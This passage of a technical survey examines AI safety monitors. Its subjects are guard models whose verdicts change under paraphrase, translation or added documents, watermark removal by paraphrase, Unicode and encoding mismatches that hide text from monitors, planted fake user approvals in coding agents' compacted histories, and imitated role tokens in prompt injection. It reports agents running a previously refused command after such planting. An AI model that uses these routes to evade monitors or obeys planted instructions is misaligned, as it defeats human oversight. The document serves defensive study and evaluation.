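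The type of error tended to depend on model size. Every significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, caught only 54% of unsafe steps in English and about 47% in Amharic. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters lost no recall, but most of them blocked more safe steps in at least some languages. The frontier models' results barely changed, although researchers tested only Gemini among them in Swahili and Amharic. Small guards had the most trouble with those two languages, which have little training data. Among the nine guards below 13 billion parameters, the average flip rate above placebo was 1.5 points in French and 4.4 in Amharic.

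ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed its verdicts most often, with 12.1% changing in Swahili. Its accuracy didn't suffer, since it blocked about 39% of safe steps in Swahili, compared with 44% in English, and its recall was almost the same. A high flip rate is a sign of instability, but labels are needed to tell whether the new verdicts are worse.

The averages also hide large effects on single instructions. For one request for a hotel in Paris, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps in English and 92% in Turkish. With only 58 instructions, a few like this can strongly affect a guard's result, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

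Gemini's verdicts were stable because it could identify the unsafe steps in this benchmark without the user's request. When the researchers withheld the request entirely, Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. The rest of the record would not be enough in the sales office, where emailing customers is unsafe partly because the employee wrote "Ask me before anything goes out". The benchmark can't show whether Gemini would apply such a condition, in English or any other language.

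Language also affects models that grade text. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Fu and Liu, who found low agreement between the verdicts of judge models on parallel texts in 25 languages.

### Why the two studies differ

Pinneri and Louizos's figures on English paraphrase aren't comparable with Demirkiran and Ernstberger's, which seem to show far less harm. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard had to judge, whereas Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the request and left the action, which usually held the decisive evidence, unchanged. The two studies also had no guard in common.

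The two studies also count flips differently. Pinneri and Louizos report separate rates for answers scored safe and unsafe, count an answer as flipped if any rewording changes the verdict, and use no placebo. Demirkiran and Ernstberger average over all steps and individual rewordings, then subtract the noise. The rough estimate of 1.3% for LLaMA Guard 8B across all answers would not stand out among the agent guards' results. Researchers would have to test the same guard on both tasks with the same measure to find out whether judging actions makes a guard more stable.

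### Verdicts that change when documents are added

A safety classifier can change its verdict on a text when only the surrounding text changes. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the user's query. She et al. added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries. The five classifiers tested changed 10.9% of their verdicts on average, and Llama Guard 4 changed 24%. When the classifiers judged a model's responses instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

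The study had no placebo condition, so some of these flips may be noise. But noise alone should change verdicts about equally often in each direction. On harmful queries, an average of 72% of the flips went from right to wrong, compared with 33% on 1,569 harmless queries. Both results fit a shift towards "safe" verdicts, which would make guards miss more harmful queries and raise fewer false alarms on harmless ones. For most guards, one passage caused nearly as many flips as ten, and randomly chosen passages also caused flips, so neither length nor relevance seems to be the main cause.

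Two simple remedies helped little. More reasoning reduced gpt-oss-120b's flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced flips on queries for three of the five, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one.

An agent collects similar text with every web page or file it opens. Claude Code's guard model avoids this influence because it never receives tool results.

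### Which deployments are exposed

A small safety classifier is most likely to miss harmful text that another model has just rewritten, especially if the rewrite softens blunt language. The classifier's score then depends almost entirely on the wording, and a modest drop can put the text below a fixed threshold.

Small, purpose-built agent guards are at risk when users write in languages other than English, and English-only tests won't reveal the problem. Guards that receive retrieved documents along with the text they judge are at risk in any language. She et al. found flipped verdicts even in a model with 120 billion parameters.

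The deployment least exposed to rewording and translation is a frontier model that judges concrete actions whose danger is visible in the record. This evidence doesn't cover actions that are unsafe only because they break a condition the user set. A guard like Claude Code's, which receives less of the record, may depend more on the exact wording of the request than the guards in the benchmark did.

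Operators can check their own guard by running it on the same labelled records with the original request, with only the request's whitespace changed as a control, and with the request translated. Long requests with several numbered tasks are especially worth testing, because they repeatedly produced some of the largest changes in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests.

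## Paraphrase and the watermarks that identify AI text

A paraphrase can erase a watermark even if it doesn't change a guard model's verdict. If the watermark survives, a monitor with the right detector can learn that a model probably wrote or rewrote a text, such as an email that appears to come from a person, but the watermark doesn't show whether the text is safe.

### The green-list watermark

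Many later designs build on the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* in 2023. A language model normally picks its next token at random, favouring those with high scores. The watermark changes this in four steps:

1. Software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
2. The number splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here of equal size.
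3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks from the adjusted scores, so green tokens win more often when several would fit.

The watermark's bonus makes almost no difference after "the capital of France is", because only one word fits. The watermark therefore builds up mainly where several words would fit.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text. In text written without the key, each token is green with probability γ, which is 0.5 for an even split. If the tokens are independent, the count averages γT with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that average:

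z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose 140 of 200 tokens are green, where 100 are expected. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag this text. In theory, it would wrongly flag about one unwatermarked text in 32,000.

### The count after a paraphrase

Now suppose a paraphrase replaces 60% of the tokens, and half of the new tokens are green by chance. The 80 surviving tokens include 56 green ones and the 120 new tokens include 60, for a total of 116. The z-score falls to about 2.3, and the detector misses the text.

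A longer text can make up for the loss, because the excess of green tokens grows in proportion to T while the standard deviation grows only with √T. At 58% green, z = 0.16√T, which reaches 4 at 625 tokens, compared with 100 for the original text. If a paraphrase preserves a share s of the excess, the text has to be 1/s² times as long to reach the same score. Even at 625 tokens, about half of such paraphrases would go undetected, because 4 is their average score. Catching 90% of them would take about 1,070 tokens.

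The example assumes that a surviving token stays green. That holds for Unigram, a variant with one fixed green list. In the original design, the list depends on the previous token, so the signal survives only where two neighbouring tokens do. If the replacements fall at random, this is true of 16% of tokens (0.4 × 0.4):

| Text | Green tokens of 200 | z | Length at which z averages 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
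| Original | 140 | 5.7 | 100 tokens |
| 60% replaced, fixed list | 116 | 2.3 | 625 tokens |
| 60% replaced, list depends on previous token | 106 | 0.9 | about 3,900 tokens |

Real paraphrases often keep whole phrases, so the loss should usually be smaller than in the last row. One drawback of the fixed list is that outsiders can work it out more easily.

A summary damages a watermark more than a paraphrase as long as the original text does, because it also leaves fewer tokens to count. In a one-line summary of 20 tokens, 19 would have to be green to reach the detection threshold.

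### Stress tests

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) found that watermarks often survived paraphrase in long passages, because rewriters tend to keep fragments of the original. After people had thoroughly rewritten a text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

Later tests found much heavier losses. *VOW* (2026) compares several watermarks on text paraphrased by GPT-3.5 Turbo and by the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. None remained reliably detectable, and the green-list variants did worse against GPT-3.5 Turbo than earlier work had reported. Replacing words with synonyms did less harm, and several watermarks were still detectable in over 85% of those texts when the passages were long enough. Greater length didn't help in the same way after paraphrasing, and for one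 scheme, detection approached zero as the passages rewritten by GPT-5.6 Luna grew longer.

Two other evaluations from 2026 include SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that works without a green list. The model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking score for each candidate, and a knockout tournament that favours higher scores selects the next token. The detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them.

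In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) generated watermarked texts from 100 prompts and altered them in nine ways. For the Unigram watermark, the average z-score started at 8.43. Deleting, swapping or replacing words left it between 5.5 and 7.3. So did translating the text into another language and back, probably because many of the original words return. The strongest paraphraser cut it to 0.93.

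Ng and colleagues counted a watermark as removed only if z fell below 0, which gave that paraphraser a success rate of 23%. This rate understates the damage, because the highest z-score after its paraphrasing was 3.54 and a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed every text. Some texts that had never carried a watermark also scored above 0, so even complete removal would not have produced a 100% success rate. The unwatermarked texts' scores had a standard deviation of 1.39 instead of the theoretical 1, which suggests that real false-positive rates may exceed the calculated ones.

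In the second evaluation, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) examined whether watermarks could serve as evidence in court. They tested the original green-list design, Unigram and a public version of SynthID-Text on 30 texts each. They had a small model paraphrase each text repeatedly and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning too much. Of 200 paraphrases of texts that the detectors had initially flagged, 199 lost their watermark.

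That result is less decisive than it looks. The 200 paraphrases came from only 20 texts of 50 tokens each. If the vocabulary is split evenly, 40 of the 50 tokens have to be green to reach the threshold of 4 that the study used for the two green-list designs. The detectors missed 70% to 83% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, and those they caught may have been close to the threshold. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts.

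Larger tests have given similar results. Tamim and Khan cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which a single ChatGPT paraphrase reduced detection to below 30% for all ten watermarks tested. The loss is sometimes smaller. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark tied to how some models route each token through different internal parts. After a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrased the texts, the detector still identified 35% of those from one source model and 57% from another, while wrongly flagging at most 1.1% of other paraphrased text.

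### Watermarks in whole sentences

If a paraphrase changes a text's words but keeps its meaning, a watermark in the meaning might last longer than one in the words. Sentence-level watermarks use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a sentence means. In SemStamp, an early design, the previous sentence determines which region of the embedding space counts as green, and the model's next sentence has to fall in that region. The detector counts how many sentences fall in their green regions.

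A paraphraser can break this watermark without changing the text's meaning. Suppose it splits the second sentence of a text in two. Neither half has the original embedding, so the second sentence probably loses its mark. Even if the third sentence is unchanged, the detector now checks it against the region set by half of the second sentence, and probably misses its mark too. Merging two sentences has a similar effect. In *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 paraphrased 500 texts, and most of the paraphrases had a different number of sentences from the original.

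AliMark removes the dependence on the previous sentence. Its key is a long secret sequence of bits, divided into blocks of eight, and each sentence should match the next block. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence. Software computes eight bits from each candidate's embedding, one for each of eight secret planes, based on which side of the plane the embedding lies. It keeps a candidate whose bits match the block. There are 256 possible patterns, so often no candidate matches exactly, and the software then keeps the closest one.

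The detector then tries to undo the paraphraser's changes. It makes one version of the text for each pair of neighbouring sentences, merging that pair, and one for each sentence, splitting it at its midpoint. It reads the bits from every version and aligns them with the secret sequence, allowing for missing and extra blocks, much as a spelling checker matches a misspelled word to a dictionary. The score comes from the best alignment. This way, a split sentence spoils the match for a block or two without disrupting the match for neighbouring sentences.

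The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected at a 5% false-positive rate, for passages that a small model wrote from the openings of book texts:

| Watermark | Unit | No paraphrase | Sentence-by-sentence paraphrase | GPT-3.5 paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Token | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| SynthID-Text | Token | 100% | 26% | 1% |
| SemStamp | Sentence | 91% | 71% | 22% |
| PMark | Sentence | 97% | 86% | 33% |
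| AliMark | Sentence | 100% | 96% | 67% |

AliMark clearly leads, but these results allow it to flag one human text in 20, which would rarely be acceptable in a monitor. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection after the GPT-3.5 paraphrase was 60% on these passages and 29% on web text from another small model. The watermark also requires generating many candidates for each sentence. Detection in the last column fell from 67% to 30% with eight candidates instead of 64. The detector tries only one merge or split at a time, so a paraphraser that restructures a whole paragraph can still defeat it.

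### Searching a store of past outputs

A provider can also recognise its model's text without a watermark, by storing everything the model writes. To check a text, the provider computes its embedding and searches the store for outputs with a similar meaning. A close paraphrase should have an embedding near the original's even if the two share few words. Krishna and colleagues proposed this method in 2023, in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*. With a store of 15 million outputs, the method detected 80% to 97% of paraphrases and wrongly matched 1% of human texts.

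This method reduces privacy because the provider has to retain every reply, including those that discuss someone's health or a company's plans. The provider also can't find the ones that a customer has asked it to delete. The search service can leak information too, since a match reveals that somebody received a similar answer from the model. A match also doesn't establish who wrote the text first. If a model quotes or lightly edits a person's email, the store will contain that person's words.

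Repeated paraphrase weakens this method too. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased passages of about 300 tokens several times in succession, and tested watermarks, trained classifiers and store-based detectors. Detection often fell sharply, while the quality of the text fell only slightly.

An organisation that runs agents could search its own logs without sending anything to a provider. In the sales office, this search could link the customer notice to the first agent's summary. It couldn't show whether a model wrote the supplier's email, because any record of that output would be in someone else's logs.

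### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for statistical or stylistic traces that models leave unintentionally. *PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025) tested 11 such detectors on versions of 16,233 human texts. A model wrote a counterpart to each text, and models paraphrased both sets, with the AI texts paraphrased once or three times.

The results use the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the two strongest detectors when shown texts in pairs:

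| Task | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Tell human text from unedited AI text | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Tell human text from AI text paraphrased three times | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Tell paraphrased human text from paraphrased AI text | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Tell one paraphrase from three | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Repeated paraphrasing barely changed RADAR's performance, although the abstract describes detectors as failing catastrophically on such text. This may be because RADAR's developers trained it against a paraphraser. Most of the other detectors were near chance even on unedited AI text, so paraphrasing could not make them much worse. RADAR's AUC makes it look better than it is, since at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 14% of AI texts, paraphrased or not.

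The third row matters most for a pipeline in which an agent rewrites everything it reads. Once a model has reworded both a human-written email and an AI-written one, the detector mostly measures that model's style.

### How far longer texts can help

Sadasivan and colleagues also derived a limit that no detector can beat. It depends on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to the same set of texts. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The best possible AUC satisfies

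AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

As models imitate human writing more closely, the total variation distance between AI and human text shrinks, and the best possible detector approaches random guessing. A watermark increases this distance for anyone who holds the key, and paraphrasing the text reduces it again.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the distance grows with the amount of text. As long as the two sources differ at all, enough independent samples will separate them. The paraphrased text from the worked example, with 58% green tokens, shows both points:

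| Length | TV between the green counts | Upper limit on AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 200 tokens | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 625 tokens | 0.95 | 0.999 |

The limit and the reply are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about how much text a detector will have and how much signal remains in it. A high AUC isn't enough either, because at 200 tokens a threshold of 4 would catch only about 4% of these paraphrases. If rewriting leaves no excess of green tokens, TV is 0 at any length, which would fit the results for GPT-5.6 Luna. Combining many short messages from one agent would give a detector more text, but only if the monitor already knows that they share a source.

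Someone trying to remove a watermark can rewrite text more thoroughly than an ordinary summariser would. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that outsiders can also infer some watermarks well enough to make human writing look machine-made. A monitor should therefore not treat the presence or absence of a watermark as proof of who wrote a text.

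### Watermarks in use

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same method, which uses a key and a few preceding words, instead of random numbers, to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey". Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the watermark now covers supported models worldwide, including in Claude Code and through the API. Six older models may not carry it reliably if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature. The detector is in private preview for regulators, researchers and other eligible organisations.

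OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The rollout starts with ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union, whose AI law requires marking (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Developers elsewhere can switch the watermark on, but only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates for mathematics were substantially lower.

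Fan (樊, 2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut watermark detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. The marks' dependence on neighbouring words could explain this. If each mark depended on a word and the two before it, randomly changing 10% of the words would leave 73% of the marks intact (0.9³), and changing 25% would leave 42%. A rough calculation from the 92% starting point then gives detection rates of about 65% and 23%, close to the reported ones.

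Mistral, a French AI company, published another design on 2 December 2026. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Outsiders can't yet check most such figures, but Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, using a simple detector with a 1% false-positive rate. The detector caught 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code, its AUC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely better than guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, because the model had so little choice in what to write. The companies' own settings may perform better, but the same difficulty applies to much of what an agent produces, because shell commands, addresses and tool-call arguments are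 short and have to be exact.

A text's watermark can also change when a model rewrites it in a pipeline. Anthropic notes that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, since Claude chose every word. If an agent running on Claude rewrites a supplier's email at length, the new text will carry Claude's watermark whether a person, Gemini or ChatGPT wrote the original. A monitor that detects the watermark can identify which company's model last rewrote the text, but not where the information came from. To check the original email, it would need access to each provider's detector, because the providers use separate keys and have no shared service.

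## Character encodings and message roles

Paraphrasing removes a watermark by changing the words. Software can also damage a safety signal without changing any words, by storing characters differently or merging separate messages into one string.

### Two versions of é

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, can represent é in two ways. One is a single character, which the common UTF-8 encoding stores as the bytes C3 A9. The other is a plain e followed by a combining accent, which UTF-8 stores as 65 CC 81. The two look identical on screen, but a byte-by-byte search for one misses the other, and their hashes (short fingerprints computed from the bytes) differ. A language model may receive different tokens for them, unless its tokenizer first converts both to the same form.

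This kind of conversion is called normalisation. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent text, such as the two versions of é, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers pairs such as ² and 2, which can mean different things. The algorithm splits each character into its parts and puts any accents in a fixed order. NFC and NFKC then recombine the parts where possible, while NFD and NFKD leave them separate. The two forms with a K in their names also replace compatibility equivalents.

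| Input | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é, either version | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 |
| 10² | 10² | 10² | 102 | 102 |
| 8½ | 8½ | 8½ | 81/2 | 81/2 |
| Cyrillic а, which looks like Latin a | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

NFC can change the bytes of a text but shouldn't change its meaning, while NFKC can change both. The fraction in the table is an example from *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft by the W3C, the web's main standards body. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Its FAQ, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, such as account names.

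Joining normalised strings can also produce a string that isn't normalised. If one piece ends in a plain e and the next starts with a combining accent, each is in NFC, but the joined text isn't. A harness that joins pieces into one string therefore has to check the joins as well.

Normalisation does not merge characters that only look alike. *Stringalign* (2026) explains that Unicode publishes separate lists of these. Normalisation also leaves in zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen. Some of them are necessary. In a W3C example, deleting one from the Persian word for "bodies" turns it into the word for "alone". Others can hide text from human reviewers, and *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that some models, especially those with tools, could decode and follow instructions hidden this way.

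### When the monitor and the model receive different input

Many file formats let a program write a character as a code. In an example from the W3C, an XML file contains the word suçon with `&#xE7;` in place of the ç. A search for the word in a plain text editor doesn't find it, but a program that parses the XML first finds it.

Tool calls can cause the same problem. In the sales office, the arguments of the second agent's call were JSON text inside a JSON record, so software had to decode them twice to recover the email. If the email greeted a customer called José, the stored record might contain `Jos\\u00e9`, and a search for his name would fail. A monitor misses text if it decodes too few times, and decoding too many times can produce text that the tool never received. As with the network detectors of the 1990s, the monitor has to process the data exactly as the receiver does.

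A guard's verdict on encoded text is also weak evidence about the decoded version. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until software has classified it again.

Two tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that Llama Guard's tokenizer needed about 35 tokens to encode random sequences of 20 tokens from DeBERTa, a small model often used for classification. Ordinary prose would probably differ less. At that ratio, if a harness used DeBERTa's tokenizer to cut a record to 8,000 tokens, a guard with Llama Guard's tokenizer and the same limit would lose the last 42% of the record.

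Text in an unusual encoding tends to break into many short tokens. *Broken-Token* (2025) reports that guards often fail to recognise such text although the model can still interpret it, and proposes the average number of characters per token as a warning sign that takes little compute to calculate. The threshold would need care in multilingual systems, because text in languages that were rare in the tokenizer's training data also breaks into short tokens.

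A format mismatch can also occur inside the monitor. Each guard model has its own prompt format and gives its verdict at a particular position. WildGuard, an open guard model, doesn't give its verdict in the first token, so software that reads the first token gets a meaningless score. The score may still look normal, because the usual formula compares only the probabilities of the two verdict words, even if the model assigns both a very low probability. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) catches this error by adding the two probabilities, which should total close to 1, and counting any other total as a format failure instead of a verdict.

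### Cleaning text before a monitor reads it

Invisible characters can cause false alarms as well as missed detections. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a simple AI-text detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human texts with added zero-width characters. Cleaning the texts reduced this to 1.0%. For texts with look-alike characters, cleaning restored detection to 86–104% of its original level.

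More thorough cleaning isn't always better. Unicode's full list of look-alikes removed 98% of the substituted characters, while the researchers' shorter table removed 62%. But the full list didn't restore detection, and it led four of nine detectors to flag more untouched human text. The shorter table caused no extra false alarms.

Cleaning can also backfire if developers apply it to a detector's training data. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained detectors on either raw or normalised text and tested each on both. Their test set came from RAID, a benchmark that includes texts altered in a dozen ways. The table shows recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

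| Training text | Text at inference | All test texts | Unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalised | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| Normalised | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% |

Normalisation turned many altered training texts back into exact copies of the originals, and deduplication then deleted these copies, removing 35% of the rows in a sample of the RAID training data. The remaining rows contained no look-alike or zero-width characters. A detector trained on them caught 11% of AI texts with look-alikes and 1% of those with zero-width characters when tested on raw text. A detector trained on raw text caught 86% and 74%, and normalising its input at inference raised both figures to 97%.

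Normalising the training data clearly lowered recall, by 14 points, when the detector later read raw text. The evidence of harm is weaker when software also normalises the text at inference, where the difference was only 2 points, or 7 in a version of the detector with extra hand-built features. Both differences are smaller than the variation between three training runs of a single configuration, which reached 11 points.

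Almost all of the benefit of normalisation at inference came from look-alike and zero-width characters, and normalisation made no difference on two other benchmarks that lacked them. All the tests were in English. The cleaning software strips accents and deletes every invisible formatting character, so it would alter French and Persian text.

A monitor doesn't have to choose between raw and cleaned text, because it can judge both. A different verdict on the two versions, or an unusually large number of changed characters, is a reason to look more closely. The harness should keep the raw bytes, since a hash or signature of the original won't match the cleaned copy, and log each change:

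```json
{
  "raw": "Limit: 10² units",
  "normalised": "Limit: 102 units",
  "form": "NFKC",
  "changes": [{"position": 9, "from": "U+00B2", "to": "U+0032"}]
}
```

*enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing AI assistants, replaces control characters with a visible symbol and has a separate function that reports suspicious text without altering it. But the framework deletes zero-width characters, so without a log of the deletions, someone reading the cleaned text can't tell that they were there.

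Tokenizers are harder to align. A guard that shares the agent model's tokenizer can process exactly the same tokens. If the guard uses a different tokenizer, the harness can decode the agent's tokens into text and check that the guard received the same text. It can also compare the guard's token count with the guard's limit to detect truncation.

### The same messages, typed and flattened

Message roles can be lost in a similar way during compaction, when the harness has a model summarise an agent's history. The harness can pass the history on as a typed list of messages. A shortened version of the sales office's history would look like this:

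```json
[
  {"role": "user",
   "content": "Get a customer notice ready. Ask me before anything goes out."},
  {"role": "tool",
   "content": "From: d.reyes@halvorsen.example\nThe K-40 will probably go up 12%."}
]
```

The harness can also flatten the list into a single string, with the roles as in-band labels:

```json
"(user) Get a customer notice ready. Ask me before anything goes out.\n(tool) From: d.reyes@halvorsen.example\nThe K-40 will probably go up 12%."
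```

Both versions contain the same words and the same roles. Suppose the supplier had pasted part of an old chat into the email, including a line that began with "(user)". The typed list would keep that line inside the content of a tool message, but in the string it would be indistinguishable from something the employee had typed, both for the summariser and for any monitor.

### False instructions in coding agents' memory

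*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026), published in October 2026 by the software security company Pixee, tested nine coding agents for this weakness. Dabirsiaghi placed outside text that imitated a user's approval in each agent's history. Five of the agents' harnesses flatten the history before summarising it, and the other four keep typed message roles. Three frontier models each wrote five summaries per harness, using that harness's real instructions and message format. Another model judged whether each summary recorded the approval as the user's own instruction. A model from a different family agreed with all 18 of the judgments it checked.

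| Harness | History format | Recorded as the user's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Flattened | 15 of 15 each (100%) |
| OpenHands | Flattened | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Cline | Flattened | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Typed | 0 of 15 each (0%) |

The typed harnesses' summaries often kept the outside text too, but described it as something the agent had read in a document. None of the 60 typed runs failed, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, so the test shows a very large difference between the formats but doesn't prove that typed roles always work.

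The imitated label caused most of the effect. In another set of tests, pi's summaries recorded labelled text as the user's instruction 87% of the time, compared with 6% for the same words without the label. In small tests with histories of up to 908,000 tokens, length made no difference. Summarising the summary again didn't correct the error. On pi, the share of histories with a false instruction was the same after five rounds as after one.

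Agents followed a false instruction almost as reliably as a real one. In one test, the summary listed a folder as off limits, and the task required editing a file in it. Agents planned to avoid the file 98% of the time when the user had set the restriction and 92% of the time when it came from outside text. When nobody had set one, they avoided the file 6% of the time. A monitor that compared these plans with the summary would find nothing wrong, because the summary supports them.

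Dabirsiaghi also ran complete sessions with pi. In three of the six sessions with a planted line, the agent refused to run a risky command, then ran it after compaction. In five comparison sessions that began with the same refusal but had no planted line, the agent never ran the command. A refusal that survives compaction gives considerable protection. When the history contained a detailed explanation of the refusal, agents ran the command in only 1 of 40 runs with planted text, even though most summaries still recorded the user's approval in runs where one had been planted.

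### Escaping labels and checking summaries

The easiest repair is escaping, which Claude Code already applies to second agents' reports. Before flattening, the harness adds a mark, such as a backslash, to any text in outside content that imitates its labels. It also has to double any backslashes already in that content, or software restoring the original couldn't tell which ones to remove.

Software that follows the escaping rule won't mistake an escaped label for a real one, but a summariser is a model and still might. Dabirsiaghi expects escaping to reduce the error rate to the level found when the labels were removed, which was 6% for pi. However, models can still read an escaped label, so that result doesn't show how they would respond to one.

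Typed roles avoid the problem, but the harness still has to keep the finished summary separate from the user's messages. If the harness puts the summary back into the prompt as a user message, everything in the summary appears to come from the user. Dabirsiaghi recommends giving the summary its own role and storing a source with each statement, a simple form of the trust labels covered later.

Telling the summariser to ignore instructions found in the history, as Gemini CLI does, is less effective. When Dabirsiaghi added that rule to flattened histories, the share of false instructions recorded fell from 53% to 46% with Anthropic's model, from 83% to 62% with OpenAI's and from 86% to 60% with Zhipu's. A summariser can follow the rule and still record a false approval, because its task is to list what the user wanted.

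The harness can also check the summary in code. It still holds the user's real messages as separate objects, so it has a second source that the flattening hasn't affected. For each claim that the summary attributes to the user, software compares the wording with the user's messages and with the outside text. If the claim is clearly closer to the outside text, the software relabels it as unattributed but doesn't delete it. A stricter setting catches more false instructions but also demotes more legitimate claims:

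| Setting | False instructions caught | Legitimate claims demoted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (strictest) | 82% | 9% |
| 0.15 (recommended) | 77% | 2% |
| 0.40 (most lenient) | 56% | 0% |

Requiring an exact match with the user's words caught nearly everything but demoted at least 72% of legitimate claims, because good summaries reword what people say. The 2% figure is uncertain because the 324 legitimate claims came from only four sessions. The 77% is probably too high for an attacker who knows about the check, since outside text that imitates the user's wording would be likely to pass. Neither escaping nor this check restores a real instruction that the summary left out, a problem the next section covers.

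### From typed roles to tokens

A language model receives the messages in a conversation as a single stream of tokens, with reserved tokens marking where each message starts and who wrote it. If outside text contains the characters that spell a reserved token, the tokenizer can encode them either as that token or as several ordinary tokens. Both decode to the same text, so a text log can't show which the model received.

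Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, compared encoding imitated markers as reserved tokens with encoding them as ordinary tokens. They used 400 cases for each of two kinds of attack, in which an agent reads a tool result that contains a hidden instruction and the imitated markers. On three of four families of open models, ordinary tokens cut the share of successful attacks by 39 to 66 percentage points. The text and the number of tokens were the same in both conditions, so the reserved tokens themselves made the difference.

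The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, showed a gap of only 8 points on one kind of attack and almost none on the other. When the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning, the first gap grew to 50 points, which suggests that it had been using reasoning to identify the imitated role from the text. This is also a reason to doubt that escaping a readable label will work equally well on every model.

A source-aware encoder tokenizes trusted and untrusted parts of the prompt separately. For the untrusted parts, it uses a copy of the tokenizer that can't match reserved markers, so the characters in any marker become ordinary tokens and no text is lost. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) presents another lossless design that prevents outside text from producing control tokens. On five open models, the design left the tokens of every attack-free prompt unchanged.

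Simpler methods can fail without an error message. A standard tokenizer option encodes markers as ordinary tokens, but only markers that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option doesn't apply to the markers around tool calls and results. Another shortcut skips the tokenizer's early processing steps. It works on plain English test strings but drops combining accents, so an é stored as the bytes 65 CC 81 would lose its accent.

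Even a correct encoder doesn't stop an attacker who adapts. The researchers let a simulated attacker replace the blocked markers with other spellings, first from a list of six rules and then by searching through more than 100 candidates. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No defence | Encoder, six rules | Encoder, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 75% | 81% |
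| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 53% | 92% |
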